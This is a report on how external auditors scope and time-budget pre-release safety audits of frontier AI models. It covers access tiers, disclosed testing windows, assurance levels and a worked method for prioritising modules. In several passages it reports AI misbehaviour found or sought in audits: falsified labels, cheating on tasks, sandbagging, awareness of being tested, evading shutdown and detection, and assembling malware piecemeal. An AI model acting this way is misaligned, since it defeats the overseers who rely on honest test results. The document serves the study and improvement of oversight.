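# Scoping and time budgeting for external audits of frontier AI models

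## What an external audit is, how long it lasts and what it costs

In an external audit of a frontier AI model, an organisation independent of the developer examines the model, the product built around it, or the developer's safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Developers usually bring in auditors shortly before a release. They give the auditors an account for putting questions and tasks to the unreleased model, and often publish a summary of the findings in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch. The auditors look for abilities that could do great damage if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They also look for tendencies such as deceiving the user, and for holes in the safeguards.

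Most audits consist of several evaluations, each of which is a test or set of tests with its own tasks and scoring. Some audits review documents instead. For example, METR (2026), a research nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy that Anthropic supplied.

Brundage and colleagues define "audit" more strictly, as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against standards, using deep access to non-public information. They acknowledge that an engagement of a few weeks would fall short of what some other industries call an audit, but still treat it as a starting point. In its summary of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on, because OpenAI kept a legal right to block conclusions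 about risk that depended on confidential information. For planning, the looser sense of the word does little harm, because a team with ten days and an unfamiliar model faces the same choices whatever the exercise is called.

### The auditors

METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, in December 2023. It mostly measures what models can do alone on long software and research tasks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives two reasons for the work: to learn what the models can do, and to try out arrangements for third-party evaluation. Twice in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing a developer's internal monitoring. Apollo Research looks for sabotage and strategic deception, including a model hiding or misstating something its users would want to know.

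The UK and US governments run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks and how they behave, for instance when assisting with AI safety research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, concentrates on national security. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. It signed agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five major American developers now give it early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

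Other firms have one specialty. SecureBio tests models on biology and biosecurity. Gray Swan builds automated attacks, and OpenAI worked with it to test whether instructions planted in outside content could hijack GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists the firm Frontier Design among the outside testers, along with METR.

Access before release is voluntary, and an institute can lose it. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States access to it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported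 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that by October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What a developer hands over

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They sort model access by depth.

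With black-box access, auditors can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's internal workings. The developer may also show them the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. It may supply several checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) or a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse requests. It may also let the auditors switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. No amount of sampling covers everything a user could type, so the result depends heavily on the auditors' skill at prompting. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have a poor record at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off).

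Grey-box access gives auditors partial access to the model's internals. They may see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, which lets them estimate how likely a rare answer is without drawing thousands of samples. They may read some of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, so it gives a better upper bound on what a determined person could get the model to do.

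White-box access, the fullest kind, lets auditors read and change the model's activations, inspect its gradients (the signals used to adjust the model during training), set their own training objective, and examine the safety filters separately. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which tampering with a model's internals exposed dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. They also call this the riskiest kind of access for the developer, because an outsider with gradients and activations could reconstruct parts of the model, though the weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout the audit.

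The borders between these categories are not settled. Charnock and colleagues place the raw scores behind the next-word probabilities (logits) under grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues place them under black-box access. An auditor who writes only "black-box access" therefore leaves readers unsure what was included, and a list of items is clearer. METR listed the following for GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an interface for programs (an API); the raw chain of thought; a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act step by step; and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

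Such answers count as information, which Charnock and colleagues divide into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results, and safety measures. The detail can range from a yes-or-no statement to full internal test reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was somewhat useful, but METR had to take it on trust.

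### From agreement to published report

The auditors and the developer first agree on what the auditors may test, who pays, what stays confidential, and who can change the report. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement limited to the model's effect on AI research and development. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. The auditors then get accounts, instructions and a first checkpoint, and begin testing. If their findings are to affect the release, they give the developer preliminary findings before it. They then write the report, submit the draft for review and publish it.

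miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates of one complete audit, METR's evaluation of GPT-5: first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, preliminary results on August 1, and public release on August 7.

The developer's review of an audit report takes days and can reduce the auditor's independence. METR drafted the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then signed off on the final wording. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. Brundage and colleagues propose formalising this process, so that companies get a set opportunity to correct factual errors without undue influence over conclusions.

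### Three limits that do not move together

A phrase like "a two-week audit" conflates three quantities. The first is the access window, the calendar period in which the auditors can use the model. The second is effort, measured in person-days, where one person-day is one auditor working for one day. The third is the amount of computing available, or the money to buy it, together with any cap the developer puts on the number of queries.

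In a hypothetical audit, five auditors have access to a model for 15 business days, which makes 75 person-days. Fifteen auditors with access for five days would also have 75 person-days and could read just as many transcripts. But they could not run a test that takes two weeks, or discover in the second week that a test from the first was broken and run it again.

Different audits face different limits. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the UK institute spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. If that median is typical, the 12 attempts together cost about $2,000, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of specialist labour. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System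 Card* (2026) reports that Apollo ran a single simulated research task 10,000 times in its basic form and 20,000 times with a prompt explaining the harm done by false data, all in a three-day testing period. The model falsified labels in 17 of the 10,000 basic runs. A few hundred runs could easily miss a rate that low, so the query allowance mattered as much as working hours, and OpenAI provided what it calls high-throughput access.

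The window is longer than the time for testing. CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, which "included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), according to a description quoted by miclchen.

### The record of access windows

Disclosed audit lengths are scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled many of them with help from Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises anyone who needs verified information to consult the originals. The quotations in that list are specific but second-hand, and the last column of the table marks them as such.

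| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed window | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | system card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
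| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | system card and METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of evaluation; access began four weeks before release | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo | less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
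| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | system card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week | system card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | system card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | system card, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, two checkpoints | system card, quoted by miclchen |
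| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | no length given | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days, with visible reasoning for 2 of them | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK institute | no length given | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |

The rows use different units, which makes the figures look further apart or closer together than they are. The UK institute's 8 days with Opus 4.5 are calendar days and include at most six working days, so the drop to 3 working days for Opus 4.6 is a reduction of at most half. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. Charnock and colleagues give the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "less than a week" in a footnote but as one week in the body of their paper.

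The length of a testing window seems to depend more on the auditor and the developer than on the year. METR's windows grew from about a week through early 2025 to two or three weeks afterwards, but audits overall show no steady trend towards longer windows. In the same month of 2026, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5.

There are reasons to doubt that these rows are representative of other engagements. miclchen left out the many engagements without a stated length. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the list gives durations for only two. Nearly every row concerns OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind appears once, for testers who had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. Whether a length is disclosed may also depend on the length itself, since developers have some reason to mention long access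 periods and evaluators have some reason to mention short ones. The version the evaluators tested may have differed from the one released to the public.

### What the rules ask for

The best-known figure for duration is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated July 2025. Its Appendix 3.4, as miclchen quotes it, calls a period of "at least 20 business days" appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". "Most" allows a shorter period for some risks or methods, and "appropriate" is weaker than "required", although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe the period as a requirement on signatories. Twenty business days are four calendar weeks. Of the dated windows in the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 could have been that long, and only if it lasted until release day, which miclchen calls unclear. The evaluation itself took three weeks.

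The Code also calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose counting black-box access with minimal information as best practice, which might be enough for a minor update. They class grey-box access with substantial information as the state of the art, suitable when capabilities jump. They class white-box access as more innovative and reserve it for cases such as a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result.

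AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, also gives a figure of 20 business days, but for a different condition. It describes this much time as "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". The figure therefore covers all stages, not just testing, and doesn't apply to a close relative of a model the auditors already know.

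In June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order requesting up to 30 days of government access to developers' most capable models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The 30 days are a maximum, whereas the European figure is a minimum. An earlier draft had 90 days, participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A classified benchmark will determine which models the order covers. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

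The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This implies that the two earlier state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require them. An annual audit of a company does not guarantee time for outside testing before each model launch. A developer that ships a new model every couple of months could comply and still release most of its models without such testing, unless another rule or its own policy required it.

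### Assurance levels and their price

How long an audit should last depends on how confident readers need to be in its findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which specifies how much confidence an audit can support and what the auditors still take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a small number of months | black-box, several model versions, some non-public information on the system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
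| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | grey-box, extensive internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | several years for the lead auditor | white-box, authority to examine anything | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | the same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard methods, and glaring gaps between a company's stated policy and its documents. The auditor will miss capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do). They will also miss deliberate concealment, because they take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor also checks those statements by rerunning a sample of the company's own evaluations and confirming that the model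 under test is the one the public uses. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 was at the least very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet achievable.

Brundage and colleagues give these prices as loose estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that depend on the scope of the engagement. The range for AAL-1 covers anywhere from several weeks to a few months of work, so it cannot be converted into a daily rate. The researchers expect automation and reusable infrastructure to lower costs, but note that auditors may want to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. An auditor can conclude that a serious engagement costs hundreds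 of thousands of dollars rather than tens of thousands, but needs its own accounts for a more precise figure.

The developer does not always pay for an audit. METR took no money for the Opus 5.5 evaluation, so its donors bore the cost. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million for all its work in the six months to August 2026. This arrangement keeps a client's money from influencing the auditor's judgement, but it also makes the supply of audits depend on philanthropy and government budgets.

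Many of the engagements described above fall at or below the lowest level of this scale. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol looks much like AAL-1, but only METR's longer engagements match that level's duration of "a few weeks". An audit of three days or a week provides less than limited assurance, however skilled the auditors are.

### The argument over length

Developers have a reasonable case for short audit windows, which Charnock and colleagues set out in detail. A longer external test can delay a release. Staff have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise, often in the weeks when they are busiest. Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model is also a security risk. Finally, the developer may change the model so much in the 20 business days before a launch that the auditors end up thoroughly describing a version nobody will use.

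Security is the weakest of these arguments for keeping audits short. The dangers that Charnock and colleagues list come mostly from depth of access, such as seeing probabilities that let an outsider work out a model's size, or knowing how to get past a filter. An auditor with that access can do many of these things in the first week. Temporary accounts, logs of who opened what, and work on the developer's premises reduce the risk however long the audit lasts, and other industries use them routinely. Audits also take a modest amount of staff time, but a single liaison and standard terms would remove much of the negotiation.

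Checkpoints that change during an audit are a harder problem. One approach is to start earlier and test several versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2024, when its outside red-teamers worked from early March on successive snapshots of a model released in mid-May. The auditors then have to repeat some tests on the last version, and someone has to decide which ones. Brundage and colleagues would favour another approach, because even an audit of the exact release version goes out of date if the developer changes the system prompt, a filter or the available tools the week after launch. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail, with monitoring in between. That is sensible but expensive, and at present mostly a proposal.

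Evaluators object to short audits because of the work they leave out. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, a team can apply existing tests and ordinary prompting and will tend to find the obvious problems, but usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one, build a harness suited to the model, or repeat a failed run. The audit may then miss a capability because nobody elicited it, or a faulty test may make the model look more dangerous than it is. Apollo's experience is consistent with this argument. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and after three days with GPT-6 Astra it warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because time was limited and the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

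METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests how auditors might use extra days. METR estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not attribute this gap to a lack of time, but closing loopholes in the tasks and running them again is the kind of work that auditors drop when time is short.

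Two things weaken, or at least narrow, the evaluators' case for longer access. First, Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so that a longer window automatically means more expert hours, but an institute that receives several models at once may have no one to work the extra days. Second, some of the most valuable preparation takes longer than any window under discussion. The UK institute needed five months for its simulated network, and twenty business days with a model would not have helped it much if the network had not already existed. Longer access helps teams that arrive with their tests built and need the time to adapt, debug and repeat them. Charnock and colleagues do not show how much more these teams would find, because they reason from the steps that an evaluation needs and do not count the problems found per additional day.

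According to METR, if future models show fewer signs of bad behaviour, training may have made them better behaved or taught them to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which through traditional testing before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A longer testing window would therefore hardly help.

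## Deciding what to examine and what to leave out

Five auditors with 15 business days can examine only a small part of what a frontier model does, and they have to choose that part before they know the model well. They record the choice in a scope, a written list of the claims, risks, systems and settings that the audit will and won't cover. They start by naming the decision the audit should inform. Next, they list the claims that decision depends on, the risks and systems behind each claim, and the evidence that already exists. Then they choose modules, which are parts of the audit they plan and budget separately, such as a set of cyberattack tasks, and write down what they have left out.

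Nine countries and the European Union recommend settling an audit's purpose first, because everything later depends on it, including the choice of benchmark and the scoring method. The recommendation appears in *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Many teams arrive with tests they have already built, which makes it tempting to begin with the modules instead.

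### Turning "the model is safe" into a testable claim

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical audit must choose between releasing the model to every customer and offering its cybersecurity functions only to vetted customers at first. Once both options are named, the auditors can tell which results would matter. A finding that couldn't change the developer's choice is of little use here, even if it is interesting.

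For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards to match. Because the models are already treated as High, another test showing that one of them hacks well would probably change nothing, while a test that finds gaps in the safeguards might lead to changes.

An audit can test a claim only if some observation would contradict it, which rules out "The model is safe." "The model won't help with cyberattacks" names a harm, but it is false of nearly any capable model, because defenders ask for much the same help as attackers. "With its safeguards on, the released model doesn't enable someone without security training to take over a company's network" is better, because it specifies a person, a system and an outcome. A testable version, with invented numbers, might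 read: "In the release configuration, testers without security training who work with the model for up to eight hours gain administrator control of our simulated office network in at most 1 of 20 attempts." Two successes in those 20 attempts would refute it. A configuration is a checkpoint together with its system prompt, tools, filters and reasoning settings.

The testable claim is much narrower than the worry behind it. It leaves out skilled attackers, other kinds of network and anyone willing to spend a month on the job. How well 20 attempts cover even the chosen case is a separate problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends stating such gaps next to an exact definition of what the test measures, and measuring sub-skills separately. To take over a network, an attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and a single pass rate would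 not show which step stopped the model.

Developers' own claims vary in precision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a specific safety claim. An auditor would still have to decide how much help is meaningful. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines a more careful claim. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment would extend to future models within a stated range. No single test could refute "very low", so auditors of such a claim have to identify the premises of the developer's argument and test the ones they can.

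### Model, deployed system or company

Auditors checking a claim about what an unrestrained model can do need to test the model itself, preferably with the safeguards off. If the claim is about what customers can get from the model, they need to test the deployed system, with the filters, tools and account checks that customers meet. Other claims, such as "nobody outside the company can copy the model's weights", concern the developer as a whole, and auditors can't settle them by prompting the model.

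Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the most important level, even when an audit examines only part of it. They worry that an auditor could be right about the part examined but wrong about the whole, and they describe four such "abstraction errors."

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the rest. Developers run many versions at once, including previews for partners, variants tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 covered the flagship, Sol, but OpenAI released two cheaper models in the same family, Terra and Luna, and adapted the safeguards to each. Testing the strongest of the three makes sense for a question about maximum capability, but a finding that Sol's safeguards hold wouldn't carry over to Luna. Auditors probably overlook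 even more when models are used only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that outsiders can see little of how companies use their most capable models internally.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire because of configuration drift, in which the system changes around an unchanged checkpoint. A finding that a model can't send anything out of its test environment no longer holds once the developer connects the model to an email tool. Smaller changes can matter too, such as a relaxed filter threshold or a rule that sends some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day.

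A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, a model may refuse to write a piece of malware but still write each component when a user asks in separate chats or when a harness chains many small steps together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low for a model with worrying abilities. Auditors who test only the model on its own can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

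The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public interface with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring but leave the servers that store the model's weights less protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested. At least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

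Their remedy is to have a lead auditor examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Records of hardware use might reveal a large unannounced training run. Work that broad belongs to the higher AI Assurance Levels and is far more than a three-week audit can cover, and the case for it rests more on plausible examples than on results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also want assessors to examine how an organisation builds a system as well as how the system performs. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the method. But they don't try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, and neither paper counts the serious problems that a company-wide audit finds and a model audit misses.

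METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents in use inside four developers. METR now recommends asking what a developer's internal incidents reveal about misalignment, whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's capability growth.

A team with three weeks and access to one model can't answer those questions. It can still go through the four errors while writing its scope, asking which other versions exist, what the developer could change next week, what customers might combine the model with, and what is behind the interface. If it can't find out, it should limit its conclusion to the configuration it tested.

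### Arguing from an earlier model

Before planning new tests, auditors collect what others have already found. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests mostly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. It thinks targeted confirmation of the developer's work may be enough for models far from any threshold. Reading existing evidence also takes effort. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence.

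Auditors can save the most work by showing that a new model differs little from one they have already examined. METR did this in November 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to produce AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or AI capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring resources, keeping them and evading shutdown without human help. METR regards both as precursors of an AI takeover. It therefore only had to show that the new model was an incremental development, rather than build a new case about either danger.

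METR had defined "incremental" as an improvement no greater than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in architecture or in the model's opportunities to act. It replaced this definition because it depends on how capable the next model turns out to be, which is what a forecast is supposed to predict. The new limit is based on inputs. It covers the next six months of development, assuming no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no exceptional jump in computing.

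GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon, METR's measure of task length, of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was on trend. To project the trend to April 2026, METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates, allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models internally 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR adopted 20 hours as a conservative upper bound.

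Finally, METR compared that bound with the two dangers. To work ten times faster, researchers can spend at most a tenth of the original time on supervision. METR thinks that, in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. The agents would therefore have to work almost unsupervised, which is implausible if they fail more than half of 20-hour tasks. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, since the agent would be hiding from police and fraud investigators. METR added that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its benchmark.

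Several premises depended on statements from OpenAI, which METR listed and openly said it had not verified.

| Premise | METR's own evidence | OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a small step up from GPT-5 | time horizon on trend; ten failed attempts at two tasks of over 20 hours, six of them by an earlier checkpoint | abilities in line with the increase in training compute |
| The tests brought out its full ability | two other harnesses seemed to do worse; extra token budget helped little | no artificially suppressed abilities; all techniques known to raise performance drastically shared with METR |
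| The model did not underperform on purpose | no sign of it in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning | no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model has no easy opening for sabotage inside OpenAI | none reported | no reliance on it for critical safety work; some human oversight of security-critical work |
| Six more months of development stay below 20 hours | projection from several years of data | confidential information about METR's assumptions |

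The argument fails if one of these statements is false in a way that matters, if the trend breaks, or if the danger arises in another way, such as through sabotage within an AI company, which METR itself mentions. A less obvious weakness is how time horizons are measured. METR (2026) later reported that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so METR could not reliably tell whether a model had reached the 20-hour bound.

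The forecast ran only to April 2026, and by June METR could no longer say where the trend stood. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the model's cheating as success had raised the estimate only to 3 hours 50 minutes, too little to affect the conclusion. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the estimate greatly, as described earlier, and discarding the cheating runs gave a third estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Only the lowest of the three estimates, about 11 hours, is inside the earlier projection, and METR considers none of them robust. METR relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This put METR in a weaker position than in 2025, when it had checked a new model against the trend, because it was now using the trend in place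 of part of the check.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a safer version of the argument. Anthropic had already assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 is not more capable overall, so the argument doesn't require extrapolation. It still depends on the Fable 5 assessment being sound and on Opus 5 not being stronger than Fable 5 in some particular area.

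### Choosing modules when days are short

Even after borrowing from earlier work, auditors usually have more candidate modules than they have time to examine. The international network's guidance on setting priorities with limited resources refers evaluators to a *Science* article on proportionality, a principle of EU law. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) is written for regulators who must decide which tests to require of a developer, but its reasoning applies equally to how auditors spend their own time.

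Under this principle, a test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test yields enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge suitability by how realistic the test is, whether it can detect meaningful changes in performance, how closely it relates to the risk, and how sound the measurement is. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative with less burden. Burden includes money, computing, labour and intrusion into the developer's business. A test is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

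Three cyber benchmarks differ in what they cost and how much they reveal about a model. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code segments that contain the planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's working conditions and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could therefore start with HonestCyberEval and demand a more expensive benchmark only if the result is unclear or worrying.

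A screening test saves a lot of work when models fail it. It may save little with the strongest current models, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's simulated network every time. It also assumes that a model that fails was trying to succeed.

Mougan and colleagues give no formula for the final balance, which they consider a matter of scientifically grounded judgement. An auditor with a fixed number of days needs a cruder method. One simple rule is to multiply the chance that a module will change the decision by a weight for how much a wrong decision would matter, then divide by the days the module takes. Suppose the hypothetical audit has 35 of its 75 person-days available for testing and four candidate modules. One is a check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. All the figures are invented.

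| Module (illustration) | Person-days | Chance of changing the decision | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging checks | 10 | 10% | 3 | 0.030 |
| Cyber tasks | 20 | 15% | 3 | 0.0225 |
| Repeat biology tests | 5 | 2% | 5 | 0.020 |
| Multilingual refusals | 15 | 20% | 1 | 0.013 |

For the cyber tasks, the calculation is 0.15 × 3 ÷ 20 = 0.0225. The top three modules take exactly 35 days. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests in other languages is the most likely of the four to change the decision, but it ranks last because the auditors judged a mistake there to be less serious.

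The ranking is sensitive to the estimated chances. If the chance for biology is 1% instead of 2%, its score halves to 0.010 and it drops to last place. At 4% it scores 0.040 and comes first. No auditor can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 4% one, so the biology module's rank is unreliable. In this example the uncertainty matters little, because only five days depend on it. If the auditors settle on 1%, they might spend those days on a third of the multilingual module, provided it can be split up.

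Filling the days from the top of the list can also miss the best plan. Suppose users report that the model readily answers harmful requests in Swahili, and the auditors raise the multilingual chance to 36%. The module now scores 0.024 and ranks above the cyber tasks. Going down the new list, the auditors take sandbagging and multilingual refusals (25 days), skip the cyber tasks because they no longer fit, and add biology. That plan leaves five days unused, and its total value, before dividing by days, is 0.30 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.76. The original three modules are still worth 0.85. The multilingual module belongs in the best plan only if its chance is above 40%, because then it and the cyber tasks fill the 35 days and are worth more than the original plan. With modules this large, auditors should therefore compare whole plans as well as scores.

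The rule also treats the modules as independent, but the sandbagging check's value depends on the others. A low score on the cyber tasks is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Suppose readers would discount the cyber and biology results by a fifth without the check. Those results are worth 0.55 together, so the check preserves another 0.11, and its score rises from 0.030 to 0.041. That extra value disappears if the auditor drops the other two modules. If the check finds sandbagging, the low scores elsewhere are only a lower bound on what the model can do, and 25 days of testing may need repeating.

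A clean result restores only part of the lost confidence. METR used an automated monitor to search for sandbagging in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. It flagged seven runs, which METR read and judged to be false alarms, but METR drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample.

If a developer is determined to release the model, the chance of changing the decision is near zero for every module, and by this rule none would be worth examining. Auditors do better to estimate how likely a result is to change the mind of someone who takes the evidence seriously. These estimates will still be guesses. Their main use may be to reveal that one auditor has 1% in mind and another 4%, while there is still time to discuss the difference.

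### Recording what was left out

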